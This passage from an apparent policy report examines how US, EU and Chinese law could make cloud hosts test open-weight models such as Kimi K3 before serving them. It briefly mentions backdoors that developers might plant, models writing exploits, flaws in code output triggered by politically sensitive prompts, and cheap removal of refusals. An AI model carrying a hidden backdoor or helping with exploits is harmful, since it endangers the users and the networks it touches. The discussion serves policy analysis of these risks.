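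For large clouds, the order would probably have worked as a ban, because no host can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. Yet the order might have missed the harms that safety testing is meant to prevent, because a breach usually means that an intruder has got into the systems of the host or its customer. If a criminal used a well-secured copy of K3 to write an exploit and attacked somebody else with it, there would be no such breach.

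Officials who did not want regulation to slow innovation stopped all four measures.

### The revival after Kimi K3

The idea returned in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. By then, some opponents of restrictions, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left the White House. About a week after the launch, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, that is, of training K3 on that model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

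Moonshot denied the accusation, according to VOA (2026). Uren notes that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor of Moonshot, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. The accusation also had little to do with safety, since a penalty for distillation would depend on how a model was trained, not on whether it was dangerous.

The New York Times reported that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent weeks debating what to do. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* lists the options as sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. The cloud ban would have forbidden dealings with the developers rather than the use of their models, and a host that downloads free weights may never deal with the developer.

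The industry objected quickly. On 24 July, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to defend open models. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, 179 AI companies sent the administration a letter asking it to preserve American developers' access to open models that were already available worldwide, "with proportionate safeguards". OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Just Security points out that the letter did not mention China.

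The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. It may also have had a diplomatic reason, since Chinese leader Xi Jinping was due to visit in September and industry officials expected no hard measures before then. Uren had written in July that new Entity List designations seemed certain, but by mid-October the government had made none over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

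### The charge of protectionism

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, made the best-known version of the objection. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* quotes him, the day after K3's launch, blaming the push for controls on hysteria, fear and "companies seeking regulatory capture". Two days later, he wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. One of Axios' sources said that these laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which gave them an unusually strong interest in eliminating cheap rivals.

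Their opponents had money at stake too. Nvidia sells the chips that hosts use to run open models, while Amazon and Google sell hosting. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power.

The closed laboratories also took different positions. OpenAI eventually signed the letter and argued that the progress of Chinese open models made a national framework necessary. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open models, but it wanted testing and policies to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

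The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) later made the fullest statement of the security case, in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, because companies adapt and rename them and build them into other products. They also fear dependence on Chinese models, because the developers are running at heavy losses with state support and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the best models.

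Just Security cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Running the model on an American server would not change that. The House committees were more worried about attackers. In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete exploits without human help about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

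A model's origin matters for some of these dangers, such as dependence on Beijing or flaws planted by a Chinese developer. But an exploit does the same damage whoever trained the model that wrote it, so a test for that danger should apply to Amazon's Ergo as well as to K3. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, also says it is unclear how a ban by origin would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe.

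The charge of protectionism is therefore strong against a ban on Chinese models but much weaker against a test that American models must also pass. Some supporters of restrictions agree, at least partly. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argues for action against Chinese developers, also warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

### What the government has done instead

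Since the summer, the government has mostly limited its own use of AI. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would extend the ban to AI models from any "foreign entity of concern" and to software built on them. A section of the Senate's proposed defence bill would make the Pentagon stop using models from ten named Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek. Zhou describes both as proposals, and neither would stop a host from selling K3 to a private customer.

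In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory on Chinese developers' copying of American models, another form of the warning that officials had abandoned in 2025.

Officials have also discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and would have to say so on its website. The rule would be meant to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would help a regulator learn where the models are used, but Airbnb's customers could not tell from it whether anyone had tested Qwen.

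### Why the voluntary framework does not fill the gap

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to advanced models before releasing them. The framework may be the start of a testing requirement for closed American models. But Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework's terms do not restrict an open model once the developer has released it. The White House does not plan to publish the framework.

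The framework works because American developers want the government's goodwill. Moonshot has much less reason to seek it, and a developer that publishes weights anonymously has none. Even if Moonshot submitted its next model, the framework would not require a host to wait for the result. Joseph Hoefer, an AI policy lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and that restrictions on Chinese models were a separate fight.

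A closed American model may therefore face government review while an open Chinese model of similar strength reaches cloud hosts without it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, thinks this could help Chinese open-source companies, which the administration presumably does not want.

### How Kimi K3's licence creates a transaction

The licence for earlier Kimi models required large commercial users to do little more than display the model's name. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has total revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The threshold includes revenue from sources other than K3, so the requirement applies to Fireworks and Together AI as well as Amazon. A company that runs K3 only for its own purposes does not need an agreement.

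Moonshot needs hosts to meet demand and wants a share of what they earn. Training K3 was expensive, and other companies were earning money from Moonshot's free models. In July, Moonshot was so short of chips that it had to stop accepting new subscribers.

The large cloud companies were willing to do business with Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft's customers could use K3 through Fireworks three days after the weights were released. In late August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). By 21 September, Amazon was offering K3 on Bedrock and sharing revenue with Moonshot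 based on usage, according to 吕's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Amazon, which had joined the letter in defence of open models, was paying Moonshot, a company the Treasury Secretary had threatened with sanctions two months earlier. The payments make the arrangement much easier to regulate than a download, because American law has many ways to forbid a payment or a contract with a foreign company. If the government had sanctioned Moonshot in October, Amazon would have had to stop the payments and would probably have lost its permission to sell K3.

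The contract helps a regulator only in some cases. A host with revenue under $20 million does not need one, and Moonshot could remove the clause. If sanctions made the revenue share uncollectable, Moonshot would lose nothing by letting every host use K3 for free, and its models would at least stay popular.

Many other open models involve no contract of this kind. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model without contacting the developer. A model released anonymously has no known developer for a host to pay or for the government to sanction.

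A host has no permission to use leaked weights, so their owner could demand that hosts remove the model and sue those that refuse, although American courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights. This would be a strong tool, but the owner, a private company, would decide whether to use it, and that decision would not depend on whether the model was dangerous.

### The powers the government already has

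The administration could try to use several existing powers against hosts. None of them was written for safety testing.

| Power | What it permits | Could it carry a testing condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology supply-chain (ICTS) rules | Commerce can forbid or set conditions on dealings in technology from countries such as China and Russia | Yes, but only for models from those countries |
| Entity List | Commerce can require a licence to supply a named company | Hardly, because it does not control what American companies receive |
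| Emergency sanctions | The president can forbid dealings with a named foreign company | Only for foreign developers, and perhaps not for free downloads |
| Export controls on models | Commerce can require a licence before foreigners get access | Perhaps, but only for foreign users |

The Commerce Department's rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS) are the best fit. Just Security suggests that Commerce could use them to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or from routing traffic to Chinese APIs. The routing ban would matter because more than half of the tokens in the August table of OpenRouter traffic went to Chinese developers' own services, which no duty on American hosts would affect.

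Commerce has set two precedents. In June 2024, it banned Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services and the software had deep access to its users' computers. In January 2025, it banned a whole category of products, Chinese and Russian technology that connects cars to outside networks. A similar ban could name Moonshot alone, or it could define a class of models and use test results to decide which of them to restrict.

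Neither precedent fits open weights very well. Kaspersky's software received constant updates from the company, whereas a copy of K3 on an American server has no connection to Moonshot. A court could ask what power Beijing still has over that copy, and the government would have to rely on the possibility of a backdoor. The connected-car rule also exempts most freely available open-source software. A host's lawyers would certainly cite that exemption, although the comparison is imperfect because people can read source code but not weights.

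Commerce can also allow a transaction on conditions, so it could in principle permit hosts to serve only those Chinese models that had passed CAISI's tests. It could attempt to impose this testing requirement without a new law, but the requirement could not cover Mistral Large 4 or Ergo. For an anonymous model, Commerce would first have to show that the developer was under the control or jurisdiction of a listed country, which could take longer than testing the model.

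The Entity List is much weaker than the July threats implied. Axios' source said that a listing would effectively stop Americans from accessing a laboratory's models without a licence. But Z.ai is already on the list under its other name, Zhipu, and the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf still built in its models. CAISI, which belongs to the department that runs the list, downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, while a host only receives the model. In Just Security, *Regulate, Don't Ban* calls export controls on imports a "puzzling idea". A listing might still frighten cautious companies, and it could cause trouble for a host that sends Moonshot technical data while setting up K3.

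Sanctions would rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president forbid dealings with foreign companies after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. They could quickly end Amazon's contract with Moonshot. But Congress exempted "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings in any format, from the act. *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025) called for a more systematic framework for Chinese software and connected technology. Harrell has also argued that downloading an open-weight model might count as an exempt transfer of information and not as a service that the government can control.

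In 2020, the first Trump administration used IEEPA to try to stop American companies from distributing and hosting the video app TikTok, and two federal courts blocked it, partly because of this exemption. The ICTS rules also rest on IEEPA, so a host could raise the same objection to them. The government's best reply would be that a model's answers do not exist until the host computes them, which makes hosting look more like a service than like importing a finished book. Nobody knows whether a court would accept that, though K3's revenue-sharing contracts would make it easier to argue.

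Export controls on models themselves are the newest and least certain possibility. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to certain models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a requirement this broad unprecedented and reports that a customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing that the requirement exceeds the department's authority. If the government wins, it might require American hosts to get a licence, perhaps after a test, before serving particular open models to foreigners. Such a rule could apply to models from any country, but it would not stop attackers in the United States from using them. Export law also generally does not restrict published software, so the government would have to argue that using K3 remotely is different from downloading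 it.

Trade law does not easily solve these problems. *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests that companies with complaints about distillation go to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that this power covers physical goods, not data sent over the internet. Even if it covered data, the commission could not use it to test models for safety.

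### The First Amendment

A new Act of Congress could avoid most of these limits, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think this protection probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not the weights.

Mark and Scher discuss *Bernstein v. Department of State*, in which a mathematician challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1996, a district court agreed that the program was speech. On appeal, the judges limited their reasoning to source code, which people can read, and did not extend it to object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights resemble object code, as nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers and learn anything from them. But the case is not binding precedent, and Mark and Scher consider the constitutional status of software unsettled.

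A duty on hosts would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing weights, because anyone could still publish, download and study the model. It would be harder to defend against claims about the model's output. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to write, so a customer could argue that the government had taken away a tool for speech.

They still think an approval scheme could survive if it had proper procedures. The standard comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required a short, fixed time limit for the censor's decision and quick access to a court. The 31 days between GLM-5.2's release and CAISI's published assessment might be short enough. The Commerce Department held back the results on DeepSeek-R1 for months, which would be very hard to justify under that standard. A deadline for the testers would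 therefore help the scheme survive in court, in addition to its commercial purpose.

The choice of tests also affects the legal risk. A regulator that fails a model for writing working exploits is judging what the model can do, while one that fails it for repeating the Chinese government's view of Taiwan is judging an opinion. American courts are more hostile to restrictions based on opinion than to almost any other kind. Some standards proposed for Chinese models include political loyalty. The government could publish findings on loyalty for customers to read, but it would be legally safer not to make them a condition of passing.

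In 2024, Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The Court relied mainly on the danger that China would collect data about 170 million American users. An American host's copy of K3 sends no data to China, so that reasoning would not support a ban on K3. The case is more useful as an example of the Court upholding a law that penalizes American intermediaries.

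### What Congress would have to add

Premise 5 holds only in part under existing law. The Commerce Department could try to make testing a condition of hosting Chinese models, and would be more likely to succeed where the host has a contract with the developer. Extending that condition to models from every country would require a new Act of Congress. Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion about approval schemes, based on the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts expect Congress to give an agency clear permission before it decides something of great economic or political importance, which would surely include deciding which AI models American companies may sell.

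The Act should impose the duty on anyone who offers a covered model to customers in the United States. The government would then not have to prove who trained the model, where the developer lives or whether anyone paid. The same rule would cover K3, R1, an anonymous upload and a leaked model. The Act would also have to name routers, because they can send American customers to hosts abroad.

Someone must also have the authority to decide that a model has passed, and CAISI now lacks it. The proposed Great American AI Act would provide testers by having CAISI run a network of approved auditors. It would have to be accompanied by a duty on hosts, a deadline, a way to appeal, and a power to order a model's withdrawal during an appeal.

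The defence bill's extension of its ban to derivative models is worth borrowing. The bill defines these as models substantially derived from a restricted model through fine-tuning, quantisation, merging or distillation. The first three leave traces in the weights, so a host can often detect them by comparing files. Distillation may leave no such trace, because the new model can have a completely different structure. An Act that made hosts responsible for detecting distillation would punish them for something they cannot check. If the duty depends on capability, hosts do not need to detect it, because a distilled model big enough to be covered must pass the same test as any other.

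Such a law would face opposition from an administration that dislikes regulation and from companies that earn money from open models. But the companies that signed the July letter asked for "proportionate safeguards", and they would find it harder to object to a quick test for every large model than to a ban on Chinese ones. The law would still have little power over a foreign host serving customers outside the United States, so those customers would depend on their own countries' rules.

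## European and Chinese rules that already bind model services

The EU and China both have rules in force for companies that offer AI models to their residents. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a powerful model to evaluate it, wherever the developer is based. China requires the company that runs a public AI service to have it assessed before launch. The Chinese system is therefore much closer to a duty on hosts, although it mostly tests for politically unacceptable answers rather than dangerous capabilities.

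### Who must evaluate a model in the EU

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. A provider develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, even for free. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of business. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list several ways to do this, including offering the model through an API or a cloud service and uploading it to a public library. A provider can be based outside the EU.

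Moonshot fits this definition for Kimi K3 because it developed the model, sold it through its own API and then uploaded the weights. Hugging Face does not become a provider by storing the files. The guidelines include an example in which the developer remains the provider after uploading a model to someone else's repository. The guidelines give no example of a host that runs another company's weights. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies that the Act covers into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and a host does not fit neatly into any of these groups.

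The duty to evaluate applies only to models with "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training operations multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. If we count only K3's 104 billion active weights, Moonshot would have crossed the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. The guidelines' annex mentions a model with just 600 million weights that was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so K3 is very probably above the threshold.

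A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. If the provider doesn't, the Commission can designate the model anyway. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities. This second power matters for distilled models, because the developer of a distilled model need not count the computing used to train the original model.

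### Why publishing the weights is not enough for an exemption

The EU AI Act excuses some open-source providers from documenting their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, and from appointing a representative in the EU. These providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The reasoning is that a developer who publishes a model's weights and architecture has already provided much of the transparency that the paperwork is for.

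The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk. Publishing a model gives people more information about it but does not reduce its ability to break into networks.

K3 would not qualify for the open-source exemption even if it posed no systemic risk. The Commission does not regard a licence as open source if it restricts use above a certain scale or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. Moonshot's licence does this for hosts with more than $20 million in revenue. The blog Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

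DeepSeek's R1 has the more permissive MIT licence, but its provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply, as do providers of all other models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

### A host that sells an unevaluated Chinese model

Suppose Moonshot had never carried out the evaluation or appointed a representative in the EU, and an American host downloaded K3 and sold access to a company in Paris. Moonshot would still have to carry out the evaluation, and it would have broken a second rule by not appointing a representative.

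A representative acts under a written mandate and, according to Friedl (2025), must verify that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation. It also gives the regulator a contact in the EU. If the provider has not appointed a representative, the representative's duties do not pass to the host. The host did not develop K3 and was not the first to offer it in the EU, so on a plain reading it is not a provider and can keep selling the model. The same reading applies to Nebius, a Dutch host, even though the Commission could reach it much more easily than Moonshot.

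The AI Act does not require importers of general-purpose models to check that the foreign provider has complied, which is strange because EU product law usually makes importers check what foreign manufacturers have done. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act does cover importers and distributors of AI systems, which are finished products built around a model. An importer of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must check that the foreign provider has completed the required assessment and appointed a representative. If the provider hasn't done both, the importer may not put the system on the market.

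Applying the importer rule to models would come close to creating an allow-list, because a host would have to refuse K3 until Moonshot showed it had done the evaluation. EU lawmakers would only have to extend a duty they already impose on other companies.

The position changes in some variations on this case.

| Situation | Who owes the evaluation? |
|---|---|
| A developer publishes its model worldwide and a host serves it unchanged | The developer |
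| The developer excludes the EU, and another company builds a product on the model and sells it there | The company that sells the product |
| The developer excludes the EU, and a host sells bare API access there | Unclear |
| A host retrains the model with more than a third of the original computing | The host, for its changes |
| An anonymous developer uploads the model | The developer, whom nobody can find |
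| Somebody leaks the weights | Possibly nobody |

In the last case, the host offered a model that it hadn't developed and that the developer had never placed on the market. Neither meets the definition of a provider, which requires both developing a model and placing it on the market.

### When the duty moves to another company

A developer can stay outside the EU's AI Act by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into an AI system and sells that system in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. In *Are you a GPAI model provider?* (2025), the law firm Weil advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to put such an exclusion in their contracts.

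The rule shows that the EU is willing to hold a company responsible for a model it did not train. It would apply to a coding tool or chatbot built on K3 if Moonshot had excluded the EU. It applies less clearly to a host, because a host that sells only API access may not have built the model into any system. A host might count as a provider when customers use its chat website but not when they call the same model through its API.

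The rule also has the unhelpful side effect that a developer could avoid the duty by adding one sentence to its licence barring European companies from using the model. Companies that used it anyway would be breaking the licence. Meta already bars EU companies from using some of its Llama models. But a developer that leaves its files open to European downloaders would find it harder to argue that it had kept the model off the EU market.

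A company that changes a model can also become its provider. The Commission's rough test is whether the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate how much computing its training used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

For K3, that fallback equals more than 5 trillion tokens of further training. On H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, this would take about 2.3 million chip-hours and cost almost $6 million at Hyperstack's ordinary rate. Quantising the model involves little or no training, and someone could remove its refusals for a tiny fraction of that sum. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet its test, which it describes as forward-looking.

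Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping a computing threshold but adding a check on whether the change introduces or increases a risk, to catch dangerous changes that need little computing. They also want any company that becomes a new provider to count as the manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability rules, which could make it pay for harm caused by defects. That would give a host with a large fine-tuning business a financial reason to test, but would not cover a host that serves the original weights.

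The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, does not appear to close the gap. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, wider permission to process data for detecting bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. None of these measures alters who counts as a model's provider.

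The EU's new rules give the AI Office exclusive oversight of AI systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This oversight would cover a chatbot that Moonshot built on K3, but not one that an unrelated French company built on the same model.

### What the EU has enforced since August 2026

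On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures, have models withdrawn and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that the office now expects providers to have appointed a representative and prepared their documents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received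 questions about copyright.

The Commission did not name the recipients. They came from different regions, according to 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), but it is not publicly known whether Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai was among them. A company that ignores a formal request gets a second one and then risks a fine, so a Chinese developer's failure to respond could become the first real test of the Act's reach.

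In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November it had gone no further than sending OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. An open letter urged EU leaders to ensure that the Act is fully enforced and that the requests for information are followed by evaluations, removals from the market and fines (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories also objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

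One reason for caution is the limited capacity of the EU's model evaluation unit, which has a staff of 36 according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The guidelines describe the Commission asking providers to withdraw models. If the Commission asked Moonshot to withdraw K3, Moonshot could close its own service to Europeans, and could perhaps use its agreements with Amazon and other large hosts to make them stop serving European customers. Moonshot could not do much about a small host that needs no agreement, and the Commission would have no obvious power under the Act's model rules to order that host to stop.

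Chinese developers also don't seem eager to take part in the EU's system. About 190 organisations signed a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, but no Chinese developer of large models did, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). European companies, however, are adopting Chinese models. Siemens, for example, is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-design software. Removing such a model would hurt European customers as well as the developer, so the Commission may be slower to try.

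### China's duty on the service

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. A company must carry out a safety assessment and file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Just Security notes that the rule applies to both foreign and domestic models, and argues that China could therefore hardly object to an American test.

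The Measures treat a company as a service provider even if it offers the model through an API, so they cover a host serving the Chinese public whether or not it trained the model. They do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer can therefore publish weights without filing anything, and a bank can run them for its own staff. It is less clear whether a host that sells API access only to businesses is serving the public.

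The applicant either tests the service or hires someone to test it. It then sends the local branch of the CAC a report, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Officials review the material and can try the service before the national office decides.

A technical document of February 2024 required the applicant to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks for the assessment. The applicant had to test the service on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The service also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of harmless ones. The last limit is sensible, because without it a service could pass by refusing nearly everything.

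The 31 risks fall into five groups: threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of the groups covers whether a model can write a working exploit or help someone make a pathogen, so a service could pass with a model that excels at both, as long as its answers to the test questions were acceptable.

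### Building on a model that somebody else has filed

The same document required a company that based its service on another company's foundation model to use one that had been through filing, a rule very like an allow-list. The 2024 document is good evidence that China tried this rule, but the wording may have changed when a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Neither document is a law, although officials use such standards when they decide on filings.

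Developers whose apps call a filed model directly, for example through its API, follow a simpler procedure: they register with the CAC's local branch instead of completing a full filing. At the end of 2024, the CAC counted 302 filed services, 238 of them added that year. Local branches had registered another 105 apps and features that used filed models. Both totals have risen since. One assessment can therefore support many products, and an allow-list would keep costs down for small hosts in the same way.

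In China, an app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, so officials, competitors and app stores can quickly check it against the public list. In April 2025, the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI, including services operating without a filing or registration. It reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase, though that count also covers other violations, including tools for making fake videos. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Measures let the CAC have other agencies take technical steps against it, which in practice means blocking it.

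### How the two systems compare with an allow-list

An allow-list would place the duty on the service, as the Chinese rules do, and focus on severe harm, as the European rules do. Unlike both, it would have someone other than the developer or the host do the testing.

| | EU AI Act | China's filing system | Allow-list for hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The developer, and sometimes a company that builds on the model | The company offering the service | The host, and the router |
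| What the test covers | Systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons | Mainly content | Dangerous capabilities |
| Who does the testing | The provider; the Commission can check | The applicant; officials review | A public institute or approved auditor |
| Approval before launch? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-hosting | No duty on the user | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |
| Business-only use | The developer's duty is the same | Internal use is outside; business APIs are unclear | Hosted use is covered |
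| Anonymous model | An unknown developer owes the evaluation | The service must still pass | Hosts refuse it until it passes |

China's experience is strong evidence that a government can hold a service responsible for a model that another company trained. Hundreds of services went through the process, and Chinese developers kept publishing some of the world's best open weights while it was in force, so a duty on services evidently does not have to stop open release.

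China's filing system is much weaker evidence that hosts could enforce tests for dangerous capabilities. Any company can put 1,000 questions to a chatbot and raise a poor score by blocking more keywords. Measuring whether a model can take over a network requires specialists and a safe place to test it, and blocking keywords won't remove the skill. Most Chinese applicants also want a filing and cooperate to get it, so the system offers little evidence of how officials would assess a model whose developer is hostile or unknown.

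China's approach also depends on powers that Western governments lack or would not want to use. The CAC can refuse a filing for political reasons, and companies have little chance of overturning its decision in court. An American allow-list run that way would probably fail the First Amendment test, which requires a fixed deadline and quick access to a judge. A filing system can also act as a trade barrier. Apple, for example, turned to Alibaba for the AI features of the iPhones it sells in China, where leading American models are not available.

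The EU, by contrast, requires testing for severe risks in open and closed models from any country, without banning open weights. But it has yet to show that it can make an unwilling foreign developer comply, and for now it cannot enforce the rule through cloud hosts instead. Premise 5 therefore holds in China, though for a different kind of test, and would need an amendment to hold in the EU.

Even an amended AI Act would not give the EU China's power to block foreign services. If every host in the EU refused to run K3, a customer in Paris could still open an account with a host in Singapore. The Commission would then have to pursue that host abroad or persuade the host's payment company to drop it.

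## What would still get through, and which harms a duty on hosts would prevent

Premise 6 is that a duty on hosts would reduce dangerous use, not just move it elsewhere. Suppose 80% of the attempts to misuse a frontier-scale open model run on cloud hosts, and half of the people the hosts refuse find another way to run it. The duty then prevents 40% of the attempts, but probably a smaller share of the damage, because the people who find another way tend to be more capable.

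Nobody has measured how much use of untested models would escape a duty on cloud hosts, or how much harm the duty would prevent. Casper and colleagues point out how difficult it is to track where open weights spread, who uses them and with what effect. But one can estimate how hard it would be to use each alternative to a host, and how much computing each kind of harm needs.

### Where users of a refused model could go

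| Alternative | Money | Skill and time | Evidence of present size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | About the same as a host | None, minutes | About 55% of OpenRouter's tokens on one day in August |
| A host in another country | About the same | None, minutes | About a tenth of the world's AI computing power is outside the US and China |
| Rented chips | A few hundred dollars for a short task | Following instructions, an hour | No figures |
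| An owned cluster | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Technical staff, weeks | Only indirect, from chip smuggling |
| Pooled private machines | Little | Considerable, days for a long task | No figures |
| A smaller model | A gaming card | Little, minutes | Millions of public models, but no count of users |

The first two alternatives require only a new account. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use. Unless a regulator had tested such models before the duty began, many people would have a reason to look elsewhere. Even without OpenRouter, they could sign up directly with DeepSeek or Moonshot. A criminal who used Moonshot would have to get past its filter, but American police could not easily obtain either company's records.

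Hosts abroad have many locations but comparatively few chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of public cloud regions, the areas in which cloud companies group their data centres. The United States and China together had 49 regions with AI chips, and the rest of the world had 52. But the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China had about 15%, which left about 10% for all other countries. That 10% would be enough for a few thousand criminals, but not for most of the honest customers of American hosts.

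That capacity may grow. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, lists the worldwide spread of Chinese cloud infrastructure among the aims of China's open releases. A Chinese cloud company in Jakarta would gain customers whenever American hosts refused a model.

Competitors react quickly when customers lose access. After the Commerce Department temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, encouraged its customers to use open weights for more independence. These sales pitches don't show how many customers left.

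Renting chips for months is harder than renting them once. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that running an open model replaces API fees with the costs of computing, engineering, maintenance and checking the results. Those costs matter to a gang that attacks every week, but hardly to someone who needs a single answer. Some criminals also run AI models on stolen cloud accounts and leave the victims to pay, as the security company Sysdig described in 2024.

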